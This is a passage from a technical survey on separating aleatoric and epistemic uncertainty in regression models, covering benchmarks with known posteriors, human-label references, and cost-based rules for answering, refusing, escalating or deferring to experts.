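
Some tests cover only the noise. In *DeepUQ*, Nevin and colleagues compared the width s of the evidential networks' Student-t with the known noise. The width was least accurate when the noise was in the pixels of the galaxy images. The outcome was the sum of 1,024 pixels, so independent noise on every pixel becomes √1,024 = 32 times as large in the sum. Because the width is constant along the equal-likelihood curve, these experiments tested how well the networks learned the total scatter but not how they divided it.

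### Four targets for the epistemic part

At a given input, let γ be the model's prediction and μ the true mean. With squared error as the loss, there are four candidates for the true epistemic value:

spread over retrained models: Var[γ] over fresh training sets

posterior variance: Var[μ | data]

posterior excess risk: Var[μ | data] + (γ − E[μ | data])²

regret: (γ − μ)²

Jürgens and colleagues proposed the spread of predictions across retrained models as a reference for epistemic uncertainty. It needs no prior, but it depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser, so they do not call it the ground truth. Posterior variance needs a prior over functions and describes what remains unknown given the actual training set. Posterior excess risk is this variance plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction available from that training set. It is the main target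 in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Posterior risk also includes the noise variance. Regret is the model's extra error compared with the best possible predictor, which outputs the true mean. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use it as their target in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

Suppose we want to predict the distance to an object. Our prior for the mean is a Gaussian centred on 10 metres with variance 4, and the noise variance is also 4. We observe one label, 14, and the conjugate update gives a posterior mean of 12 and a posterior variance of 2. The true mean is 14. We consider three models.

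| Model | Prediction | Spread over retrained models | Posterior variance | Posterior excess risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Averages 10 and the label | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeats the label | 14 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The first model ignores the data, so its predictions have no spread over retraining, but it has the largest error. The third has no regret only by luck, since nobody could tell from one noisy label that 14 was exactly right. Posterior variance is the same for all three because it doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so we can't use it to detect a bad model. Posterior excess risk is the regret averaged over the means that remain plausible. That makes it the natural target for deciding whether to trust a particular model's prediction, but we can only calculate it if we know the right prior.

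The targets agree more often than they appear to in this table. Posterior excess risk reduces to posterior variance when a model does exact Bayesian inference with the correct prior, because the model then predicts the posterior mean. Neural networks rarely approximate such inference closely.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict even with an agreed prior. One is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and the other is mutual information, the amount by which the entropy of the outcome would fall if we learned the unknown relation. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* illustrates this conflict with an example about coins.

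There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data come from input 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 is determined by a hidden bit, also set by a fair coin. Our uncertainty about that label is log 2 (about 0.69 nats), the entropy of a fair coin. All of it is mutual information between the label and the hidden bit, and the aleatoric part is zero, because knowing the bit would determine the label. The flips at input 0 are independent of the bit, so the mutual information is still log 2 after a million of them. A single label from input 1 reveals the bit and reduces the mutual information to zero. The variance split behaves the same way. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, Var[μ] at input 1 stays at 0.25 until we observe a label there, and then falls to zero.

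All of this uncertainty is epistemic under the mutual-information definition. None of it is epistemic under the other definition, so it should be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. The paper concludes that no classification can satisfy both definitions.

"More data" can reasonably include data from input 1, but whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on where the new data come from. The paper therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. A depth network whose cameras never film pedestrians has the last kind of uncertainty about pedestrians, which more footage from the same cameras won't reduce.

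A little overlap in the training set may not help much more than the extreme case of no overlap. Suppose that one training example in a thousand comes from input 1, and that labels there differ from the hidden bit 10% of the time. The mutual information starts at 0.37 and eventually goes to zero, but at least a quarter of it remains after 780 examples. Ten labels collected at input 1 would bring it below 0.01.

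New data can even create epistemic uncertainty. If two fair coins are independent, knowing the first doesn't help predict the second, so the uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric. If a sensor then reports only whether the coins match, the second is as unpredictable as before, but anyone who knew the first could now work it out, so all of the uncertainty has become epistemic.

The same paper gives a reason not to use an ensemble's disagreement as the known answer. When the networks fit their training data exactly, their disagreement at a new input comes from the starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance of the predictions. When training leads every network to the same predictor, the disagreement goes to zero even if the mutual information does not.

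### Retrained networks as the reference

Jürgens and colleagues used two simulations to estimate how much predictions vary across retrained models. In each, they drew 100 training sets from a known source, trained an ordinary network on each set, and compared the resulting predictions with the second-order distribution of an evidential network trained once. They repeated this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

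The first simulation was a yes-or-no problem with inputs between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of a "yes" varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. The evaluation also covered inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. With an outer loss and no penalty, the evidential network's 95% intervals were far too narrow. An entropy reward widened them, but they still differed substantially from the spread over retrained networks, especially where there were no training data. Changing the strength of the reward over several orders of magnitude did not noticeably reduce the distance between the evidential network's distribution and the distribution over retrained networks. That distance was fairly large even among the training data, so extrapolation alone does not explain it.

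The second simulation used the cubic curve with a noise variance of 9. The ordinary networks learned both a mean and a variance, so that they had the same task as the evidential networks. The evidential networks' average predictions matched the reference very closely, but their uncertainty about the mean did not. With the outer loss, this uncertainty shrank towards zero, and adding the entropy reward at a strength of 0.01 did not bring it closer to the reference. The earlier calculation predicts this mismatch, because the loss with that reward has its minimum at ν = 100 however large the training set is.

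This evidence is weaker for Amini and colleagues' original method. The regression simulation replaced the evidence regulariser with the entropy reward, and the inner-loss comparison shows a single training run. The regression evidence also relies on plots, whereas the classification simulation measured the distance between the distributions.

### A benchmark with known posteriors

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* provides the most direct test so far. It keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets, including measurements of concrete, wine and diamonds, but simulates the outcomes. For each task, the researchers draw a random function from a known prior, calculate its value at each training input and add Gaussian noise of known variance. They then condition the same prior on the training labels, which gives the correct posterior over functions. From the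 learner's point of view, the true function is one more draw from that posterior. The researchers confirmed that the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function at about 90% of the test points.

The researchers used three priors: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees, and small Bayesian neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily, peaked in two regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs covered either the whole range or all but the outermost fifth of the data. These choices make 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, and they generated each one with 10 random seeds.

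The main comparison covers 17 methods. For each task, the researchers chose each method's settings by how well its predicted mean and total variance fitted held-out labels. This selection did not use the true uncertainties or reward any particular split, and a practitioner with one label per input would be in the same position. The researchers then ranked up to 1,500 test inputs by each uncertainty estimate and compared each ranking with the one given by the true values.

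The average rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric ones. SNGP and a variational latent Gaussian process did best on both. SNGP, the Gaussian process on distance-preserving features, had an added output for the noise variance. The variational method uses one Gaussian process for the mean and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. An exact Gaussian process with constant noise was also among the top three for the epistemic estimates.

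The two worst methods were the evidential network and a network that learns to predict its own squared error and subtracts an estimate of the noise.

For every method, the epistemic estimate correlated more strongly with posterior variance than with posterior excess risk, and only weakly with regret. The methods mostly estimate how far the mean could vary and miss the bias in their own predictions, as with the model that always answers 10. The weak correlation with regret is partly unavoidable because the error of a single prediction also depends on chance.

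The top three and bottom two methods for the epistemic part were the same under all three priors, so Gaussian processes probably did not win just because they also generated many of the functions. Methods did have an advantage when the prior resembled them. The tree-based methods, for example, had an average rank of 9.0 on functions made from trees and 12.8 on the others. The rankings changed little between noise patterns or between full and partial coverage of the inputs.

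Rank correlations don't measure the size of the estimates, so we can't use the benchmark to check whether an epistemic standard deviation of 2 metres is the right size. The simulated problems are also simpler than most real ones. The noise is always Gaussian, and the correct posterior treats its variance as known, so the target doesn't include uncertainty about the noise level. All the inputs are tables of at most 21 columns, and the largest networks had only four residual blocks, so the results may not apply to photographs.

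### When the two outputs move together

A method could get a decent score on both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by reporting its total uncertainty twice. The benchmark therefore also compares the correlation between a method's two outputs with the correlation between the two true values. The true values are correlated because noisier labels leave the function less certain. The correlation between noise variance and posterior variance averages 0.42. It is lower when the target is posterior excess risk, and it then depends on the method because each method makes different errors.

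| Method | Correlation of its two outputs | True correlation, posterior variance | True correlation, posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with NIG outputs | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

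The first row comes from a model that predicts γ, ν, α and β with boosted decision trees instead of a network. The rank correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates is 1.00 to two decimal places. The epistemic estimate is the aleatoric one divided by ν, so ν must have varied too little to change the ranking much. The training loss may partly explain this, since it included the evidence regulariser and a second penalty that pulls every NIG towards the same weak reference distribution.

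Estimates can have a realistic correlation and still be wrong. Two columns of random numbers, for example, would have a correlation near zero but would be useless as estimates. In the benchmark, the methods with the least entangled outputs did not give the most accurate estimates.

### What spectral normalisation contributes

Deep kernel learning's correlation with posterior excess risk was only 0.38, compared with 0.65 for SNGP. Spectral normalisation may explain part of the gap, but the two methods also differ in their output layers. To isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, the researchers added it to eight other neural methods and retuned them. As a control, they retuned the same methods with a strong penalty on large weights, to test whether any firm constraint would have the same effect. This experiment used all 13 datasets and all three priors, with five seeds each.

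| Method | Change with spectral normalisation | Change with the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.023 |
| Dropout sampling | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | +0.002 | −0.001 |

The numbers are changes in the correlation with posterior excess risk. Spectral normalisation helped the methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. It had no effect on ensembles or dropout, which measure disagreement between predictions. Last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation came close to SNGP.

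Spectral normalisation also roughly halved the prediction error of the first two methods, so the better estimates might have come from a better fit. For last-layer Laplace, the researchers found that the correlation with posterior variance rose most where the network's ability to preserve distances had improved most, even after they adjusted for the change in accuracy. They found no such relation for the evidential network. Its estimates improved for some other reason, and spectral normalisation does not make the labels determine ν.

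### Red wine and white wine

Many papers have no true epistemic values to compare against, so they test whether the estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs, as the original depth experiments did. The benchmark checks this practice by training models on the chemical measurements of white wines, then using their epistemic estimates to distinguish red wines from unseen white ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

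Red wines lie far from white wines in these measurements, so distance from the training data alone is almost enough to solve the task. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a subset of red and white wines at matching distances, with an average of 134 of each. The red wines in this subset still have unusual combinations of properties, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity.

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
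|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Boosted trees with NIG outputs | 0.671 | 0.558 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Classifier trained on wine colour | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all the wines, the evidential network did no better than chance, and the ranking of the methods resembled their ranking by accuracy on posterior excess risk. The published agreement between the two rankings corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.78. After matching, the correlation fell to 0.28 and the ensemble ranked first.

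The true values help to explain the change. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the posterior variance was higher on the matched red wines by a factor of 1.36. The ensemble captured this increase, with its estimate rising by a factor of 1.49, while SNGP's estimate fell slightly. Once distance was removed from the comparison, however, SNGP followed the finer variation in posterior variance much better, with a correlation of 0.76 against the ensemble's 0.37.

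Even the true posterior variance scored only 0.643 on the matched wines, far below the classifier's 0.954. A perfect epistemic estimate would therefore do poorly on this detection task, because many of the matched red wines are no harder to predict than the white ones. The test involves one pair of datasets and a small matched sample, so it is too limited a basis for choosing a method. But it does show that which method scores best can depend on which unfamiliar inputs we choose.

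The wine test also gives a practical reason to separate the two uncertainties. Adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one made most of the neural methods worse at recognising red wine. The score of last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation, for example, dropped from 0.982 to 0.735.

### Repeated human labels

A known answer can also come from human labels instead of simulation. If many people label the same input, their answers give an estimate of the whole outcome distribution, and we can calculate a model's regret against it. Paplhám and colleagues did this for 14 methods. Their data included CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs; eight collections of specialist images, such as plankton and tree species; and APPA-REAL, in which people guess the ages of faces. Most of these are classification problems, but the age data come close to regression.

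They ranked the methods by how well each one's epistemic estimate identified high-regret inputs, and again by each of three other common tests: detection of unfamiliar inputs; active learning, in which the estimate decides which inputs to label next; and selective prediction, in which the model withholds its most uncertain answers and is scored on the total error of the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others.

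| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|
| The same test with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Detecting moderately unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Detecting very unfamiliar inputs | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The regret ranking is stable, so chance does not explain the low numbers. Each test has a different ideal score. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common each input is among the familiar and unfamiliar groups, not on the model's errors. For active learning, the ideal score is how much a new label would improve the retrained model across all inputs. The model may be badly wrong about a photograph that resembles no other, but labelling that photograph would do little to improve its other predictions. When Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret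 to choose which inputs to label, the retrained models were generally worse than when they used standard scores such as the entropy of the prediction. On the specialist images, the true regret did about as well as random choice, or worse.

Selective prediction agreed with the regret ranking because total error and regret put the CIFAR-10H photographs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. A method could therefore do well on both tests without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. On one of the tree datasets, total error and regret differed once the researchers had trained the networks on the full distribution of people's answers, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

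A test of the split needs data of this second kind. Paplhám and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts is the best way to limit both total error and regret. They then looked at two datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, the tree images and a set of pig images. Combining the two estimates brought little benefit there. Even with weights chosen on the test data, the typical method's best weighted sum came only 9% and 4% closer to the optimum than the better of its two estimates alone.

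Human answers are an imperfect reference. If most people misjudge a photograph in the same way, a model that gets it right will appear to have high regret. In APPA-REAL, the reference is how old a face looks to the people who voted, which may differ from the person's actual age by some years.

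## Choosing between answering, refusing and escalating

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it changes what a system does with a case. The system can answer, refuse or escalate. Refusing means giving no answer and incurs a fixed penalty. Escalating means passing the case to a person or a stronger system, which incurs a fee plus whatever error remains. These actions depend on different parts of the predicted variance, so splitting the variance incorrectly makes some decisions worse without affecting others.

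### What each action costs

Suppose that an error costs its square. At some input, the outcome y has an unknown mean μ and an unknown noise variance σ², and the model predicts the average of the plausible means. The expected cost of answering is then the total variance, E[σ²] + Var[μ]. Refusing costs c. For escalation, start with an ideal expert who charges a fee k and knows the true mean, but can't foresee the noise in a single outcome. The expert's answer misses y only by the noise, so the three costs are

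answer: aleatoric part + epistemic part

refuse: c

escalate: aleatoric part + k.

Answering has a lower expected loss than refusing if the total variance is below c, regardless of how much of it is aleatoric or epistemic. Escalating instead of answering reduces the expected loss by the epistemic variance minus k. The aleatoric variance cancels because the same noise affects the expert's answer and the model's. Escalating has a lower expected loss than refusing if the aleatoric variance is below c − k.

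Both c and k are in units of squared error. If distances are in metres, c = 3 means a refusal is as bad as an error of √3, or about 1.7 metres. The table uses c = 3 and k = 1.

| Input | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Answer | Refuse | Escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3 | 5 | Refuse |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Escalate |
| B, split reversed | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | Answer |

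Input A is like the shop window, because an expert could remove only 0.2 of the loss, for a fee of 1. Input B is like the pedestrian, because most of the expected error comes from the model's uncertainty about the mean, which the expert knows.

### When the split is wrong

The last two rows have the same total variance, so they can lie on the same equal-likelihood curve, in which case single labels aren't enough to distinguish them. A system that can only answer or refuse is unaffected, because it answers in both cases with a loss of 2.5. A system that can escalate may do considerably worse. If the second row is true and the network outputs the third, the system answers with a loss of 2.5, when escalating to an expert would have reduced the loss to 1.5. If the third row is true and the network outputs the second, the system escalates with a loss of 3, when answering would have kept it to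 2.5.

Once escalation is possible, the split also matters for inputs that a two-action system would refuse. If the parts of input A were 0.2 and 4 instead of 4 and 0.2, escalating would cost 1.2 and refusing would be a waste. For a total variance T, escalation is the best action if the epistemic part exceeds

k + max(0, T − c).

This threshold is 1 for input B, or 40% of the total, and 2.2 for input A, or 52%.

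The errors may not average out over many inputs, because training can bias every split in the same direction. An outer loss without a penalty drives the epistemic part to zero, so a network that minimised it would never escalate. The evidence regulariser pushes the epistemic part up. On the cubic curve, for example, the networks of Meinert and colleagues attributed almost all of the variance to epistemic uncertainty, even in the middle of the training data. With a fee of 5, a system that used this split would escalate there, for an expected loss of about 14 per case (the true noise variance of 9 plus the fee), compared with about 9 for answering. A refusal rule doesn't need the split, but it does need a correct total. These networks' total was twice the true variance, so with c = 12 they would refuse cases where answering has an expected loss of only 9.

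### Chow's rule and selective regression

The theory of refusal began with classification. Chow's rule, from 1970, is to refuse if the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss assigned to refusing. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.2, a classifier should refuse whenever its most likely class has a probability below 0.8.

Sometimes nobody can say how bad a refusal is compared with an error, for instance because the two do different kinds of harm. The user can then seek the highest coverage (the share of cases the model answers itself) that keeps the average loss on answered cases below a target, or the lowest average loss at a required coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The model answers where the expected loss is below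 a threshold, refuses where it is above, and may need to choose at random exactly on the threshold. For a target loss or coverage, only the order of the uncertainty scores matters, since the user can adjust the threshold to suit them. If the user instead sets a penalty c for each refusal, the scores must also have the right magnitude.

For regression with squared error, the expected loss of the best answer is the conditional variance of the outcome, σ². *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves that the optimal rule answers where σ² is at most c and refuses elsewhere. The rule uses only the noise variance because the theorem concerns a predictor that knows the true mean and so has no epistemic uncertainty. A model trained on limited data does have epistemic uncertainty, so it has to compare the total uncertainty with c.

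Denis and colleagues also calculate how much a fitted model μ̂ with an estimated rule loses compared with the ideal. The extra cost is the sum of two averages over all inputs:

(μ − μ̂)², counted where the model answers

|σ² − c|, counted where the estimated rule and the ideal rule disagree.

Mistakes near the threshold add little to the second term. With c = 3, answering an input whose noise variance is 3.1 adds only 0.1 more loss than refusing it. The first term is the regret on answered cases, and a threshold on noise alone does not limit it.

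Deciding when to refuse doesn't require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because we can estimate the expected squared error of an answer directly. This error is σ² + (μ − μ̂)², and we can estimate it by regressing the squared errors on held-out labels against the input. Denis and colleagues estimate the variance with this kind of regression, and one of the two algorithms that Franc and colleagues propose does the same with a classifier's losses. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) derives the same variance threshold, but trains a binary classifier to decide when to refuse instead of estimating the variance.

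### The epistemic reject option

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) study when a model should refuse because it has too little data, rather than because the outcome is noisy. They penalize each answer by its regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal predictor, and each refusal by a fixed δ. They prove that the best policy refuses if the expected regret at an input, given the training data, exceeds δ, and otherwise makes the ordinary Bayesian prediction.

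The proof first optimises the predictions, then the refusals. For a fixed set of answered inputs, the model can't change the ideal predictor's loss, so minimising regret is the same as minimising expected loss, which the Bayesian prediction does. With the predictions fixed, each input adds its expected regret to the objective if the model answers and δ if it refuses, so refusing exactly where expected regret exceeds δ minimises the objective. Under squared error, the expected regret of the Bayesian prediction is its posterior excess risk, which equals Var[μ], the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

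The epistemic reject option is the escalation rule from the cost model, with δ in place of k. Adding the aleatoric variance to both sides gives an equivalent rule that compares total variance with aleatoric variance plus δ. The rule is therefore right if somebody else has to predict the refused cases and will face the same noise, but wrong if a refusal has a fixed cost and nobody predicts the case afterwards. In the fixed-cost case, with δ = 1, it would answer input A at a cost of 4.2 when refusing would cost 3.

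Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated cubic curves with random coefficients. The noise variance rose steadily with the input, from about 1.5 at x = −2 to 4.1 at x = 2, so a rule based on total variance tended to refuse larger inputs even where the curve was well known. They compared refusal by the epistemic part, by total variance and by noise variance alone, averaging the regret on answered cases over all coverages and 3,000 trials. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every training set size. The total-variance rule was almost as good with few examples, because the epistemic part made up most of the total, but with many examples it performed like the noise-only rule.

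The simulation confirms the theorem under favourable conditions, since the model knew the exact noise variance and had the correct prior. It provides little evidence about networks that have to estimate the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance. The simulation also compared the rules by regret, which the epistemic rule minimises, whereas a comparison by total error would favour the total-variance rule.

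### Experts who are not ideal

Real experts don't know the true mean. If an expert's answer differs from it by an independent error with mean square ε², the cost of escalating is the aleatoric part plus ε² plus k. The advantage of escalating over answering then shrinks to the epistemic part minus ε² minus k. An expert may also know things that the input leaves out, which can reduce the aleatoric part. The table gives the cost of escalating inputs A and B to four different experts. For comparison, the cost of refusing A is 3 and the cost of answering B is 2.5.

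| Expert | Escalating A | Escalating B |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true mean | 5 | 1.5 |
| Misjudges the mean, with ε² = 1.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Has information that explains three quarters of the noise | 2 | 1.1 |
| Learned the mean from ten equally noisy cases | 5.4 | 1.55 |

An expert with ε² = 1.5 is too inaccurate to be worth the fee, even on input B. For input A, escalation is the best choice when the expert has extra information, such as a view of the shop window from a second angle, even though A's epistemic part is tiny. A rule based on the epistemic part would never escalate A, because the split describes what the model could learn from its own inputs, not what somebody else can find out.

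The fourth expert, like the model, has learned from noisy data. With ten past cases, the expert's error is one tenth of the noise variance, which is 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B. The model's virtual count is 20 at A and 0.25 at B, so the expert has less evidence than the model about A and far more about B. When an expert has learned from the same kind of data as the model, escalation helps only where the expert's number of past cases exceeds the model's virtual count by enough to justify the fee.

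*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) describes a system that switches from a small model to a larger one if the epistemic estimate is above one threshold and the aleatoric estimate is at or below another. In the cost model, escalation beats both answering and refusing under these conditions, with an epistemic threshold of k and an aleatoric threshold of c − k. But the system cannot refuse, so with an ideal expert it would not need the aleatoric threshold. That threshold makes sense only if the larger model also does worse on degraded inputs.

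A system that escalates can also combine the expert's answer with the model's instead of replacing it. On input B, the average squared error about the mean is 2 for the model and 1.5 for the second expert. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two answers has a squared error of 0.86, and escalation costs 2.36 including the fee, slightly less than answering. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average has a squared error of 1.27, and escalation costs 2.77, more than answering.

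The correlation between the two predictions' errors matters more when the accuracy of one prediction is unknown. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who has their own forecast and can adjust it using an AI's. If the person knows the AI's accuracy, any new information in its forecast is useful. If they know only a lower bound on how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, a fixed adjustment is guaranteed to help under squared error when the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. With a positive correlation, the guarantee holds only if the AI is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder compared people and language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found positively correlated errors. Prompting the models to look for factors others might have missed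 reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

People may also rely too heavily on a model's suggestion. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe medication, proposes that what a clinician sees should depend on why the system escalated. It suggests showing a summary of the competing treatments when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and no recommendation when epistemic uncertainty is high, because the system then has no sound basis for one. That clinicians will prefer this is still a hypothesis, and the approach would need a reliable way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

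### Learning to defer

A system can learn what an expert knows from the expert's past decisions instead of assuming it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model that either predicts or passes the case on. For each case it passes on, the training loss includes the loss of the person who then decides. They call this learning to defer. Ordinary refusal is the special case in which that person's loss is the same for every input. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. In experiments with partly simulated data, deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the simulated decision-makers were biased or inconsistent.

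Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, extend the idea to regression with several experts. The loss for deferring to an expert is that expert's loss plus a base cost. This is the escalation cost used above, without the assumption that the expert knows the mean. The base cost might be a specialist's fee or, as *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests, the computation a larger model uses. The overall loss jumps when a decision switches from answering to deferring, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. Mao and colleagues replace it with smoother losses and prove that minimising these also reduces the original loss. They can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, or add a rule to an existing predictor. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) had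 already introduced a loss of this kind for classification that requires only samples of the expert's decisions.

This approach makes the aleatoric–epistemic split unnecessary for escalation. The gain from escalating is the model's expected squared error minus the expert's, minus the fee, and a dataset with both the outcomes and the expert's answers is enough to identify both errors. If the expert knows the mean, the outcomes aren't needed either, because the squared difference between the expert's answer and the model's is the model's regret. The expert's answers provide information that single labels lack, much as a second label for the same input does. The approach requires a record of experts' answers on ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, and the learned rule applies only to the experts in that record or to people who make similar errors.

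### The risk–coverage curve

The usual way to judge an uncertainty score for refusal is the risk–coverage curve. Sort the test cases from least to most uncertain and let the model answer only the first 10%, then 20%, and so on. The curve plots the average loss on the answered cases, called the selective risk, against the coverage. If refusal costs c and the selective risk at coverage q is R(q), the average cost per case is

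q · R(q) + (1 − q) · c,

so a user who knows c can read off the best coverage.

The curve can distinguish systems that have nearly the same accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and used each system's stated confidence to decide which audits went to a human reviewer. Two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases on their own. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed reviewers for 39.2% of the cases and the second for 29.6%.

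However, the curve leaves out what happens to the cases that the model does not answer. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole system as

coverage × accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases.

Chatrath and colleagues warn that the reviewer's accuracy can depend on the threshold, because the escalated cases may be harder than average. Suppose a model answers 70% of cases and is right on 80% of them. If the reviewer is right on 90% of the rest, the system's overall accuracy is 83%, but if the reviewer is right on only 60%, it is 74%. To reach an overall target of 76%, the reviewer must be right on at least 67% of the escalated cases. They recommend reporting this break-even figure so that users can compare it with their own reviewers' accuracy.

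If we rank cases by total variance, the risk–coverage curve can't show whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is wrong. Every point on the equal-likelihood curve gives the same ranking, and so the same risk–coverage curve, although the best cases to escalate may be quite different.

The size of the uncertainties doesn't affect the curve either. Multiplying every variance by ten leaves the order unchanged, but a system with c = 3 would then refuse cases with an expected loss of only 0.4. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conversely point out that recalibration that preserves the order barely improves selective accuracy. They measure the gap between a classifier's curve and that of an oracle that ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, and bound it by five contributions: label noise, a model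 too weak for the task, poor ranking, a finite test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the uncertainty score is bad, because label noise alone can keep even the best possible score far below the oracle.

An average over all answered cases can also hide a group whose error rises as the model refuses more cases. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted people's annual medical expenses and refused the cases with the highest estimated variance. As coverage fell, the error decreased for women, who were the majority in the data, but increased for men. An artificial example shows how this can happen. The noise grows with one input for 90% of people and shrinks with it for the other 10%. A variance estimate fitted to everyone follows the majority, so the model keeps answering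 where that input is low, which is where the minority's outcomes are noisiest. Shah and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the model's features capture everything about group membership that affects the mean and variance of the outcome.

Summarising the curve by the area under it adds a further distortion. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this area for giving too much weight to confident failures. Take 100 cases with one mistake, which has a loss of 1. The mistake adds 0.052 to the area if it is the most confident answer, and 0.007 if it is the 50th most confident. The paper proposes dividing the loss on answered cases by the number of all cases, so that the mistake adds 0.010 or 0.005 instead. The new quantity is the q · R(q) in the cost formula above, so it also fits a fixed cost of refusal better.

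### Refusing when the answer is an interval

If the user needs an interval as well as a number, squared error no longer describes the loss from answering. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, score an interval by its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. On 18 tabular datasets, they tested the obvious policy of refusing when the interval is wide. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, width scored 0.72 at predicting large errors in the point estimate but only 0.38 at predicting when the interval would miss the outcome.

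Perfectly calibrated intervals would miss 5% of outcomes at every width, so width would score 0.5. The lower score means narrow intervals missed more often than wide ones, so many of the narrow ones were overconfident. Refusing to answer when the interval was wide therefore kept these overconfident intervals.

Rubi and Katz's method, SelPI, trains the interval, the point estimate and the refusal rule together in one single-pass network. The refusal rule uses two learned scores, one trained on interval quality and one on point error, and the model answers only if both are high enough. At about 70% coverage, the intervals this rule kept were typically 9% wider than those kept by the width rule, but they missed 5.4% of outcomes instead of 11.3%. On the interval score, a simpler version with one learned score beat the width rule on all 20 datasets, including two of images. It typically closed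 87% of the gap to a rule given the actual losses. Its advantage was smallest where the noise was nearly constant.

The study also tested refusing the cases on which five separately trained networks disagreed most. On point error, this did worse than refusing the cases with wide intervals on 18 of the 20 datasets. The cost model predicts roughly this result, because disagreement estimates only the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the decision to refuse depends on the total. The comparison is also biased towards width, because the point estimate always lies inside the interval, so its error can't exceed the interval's width unless the interval misses the true value.

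## Whether the thresholds hold on new data

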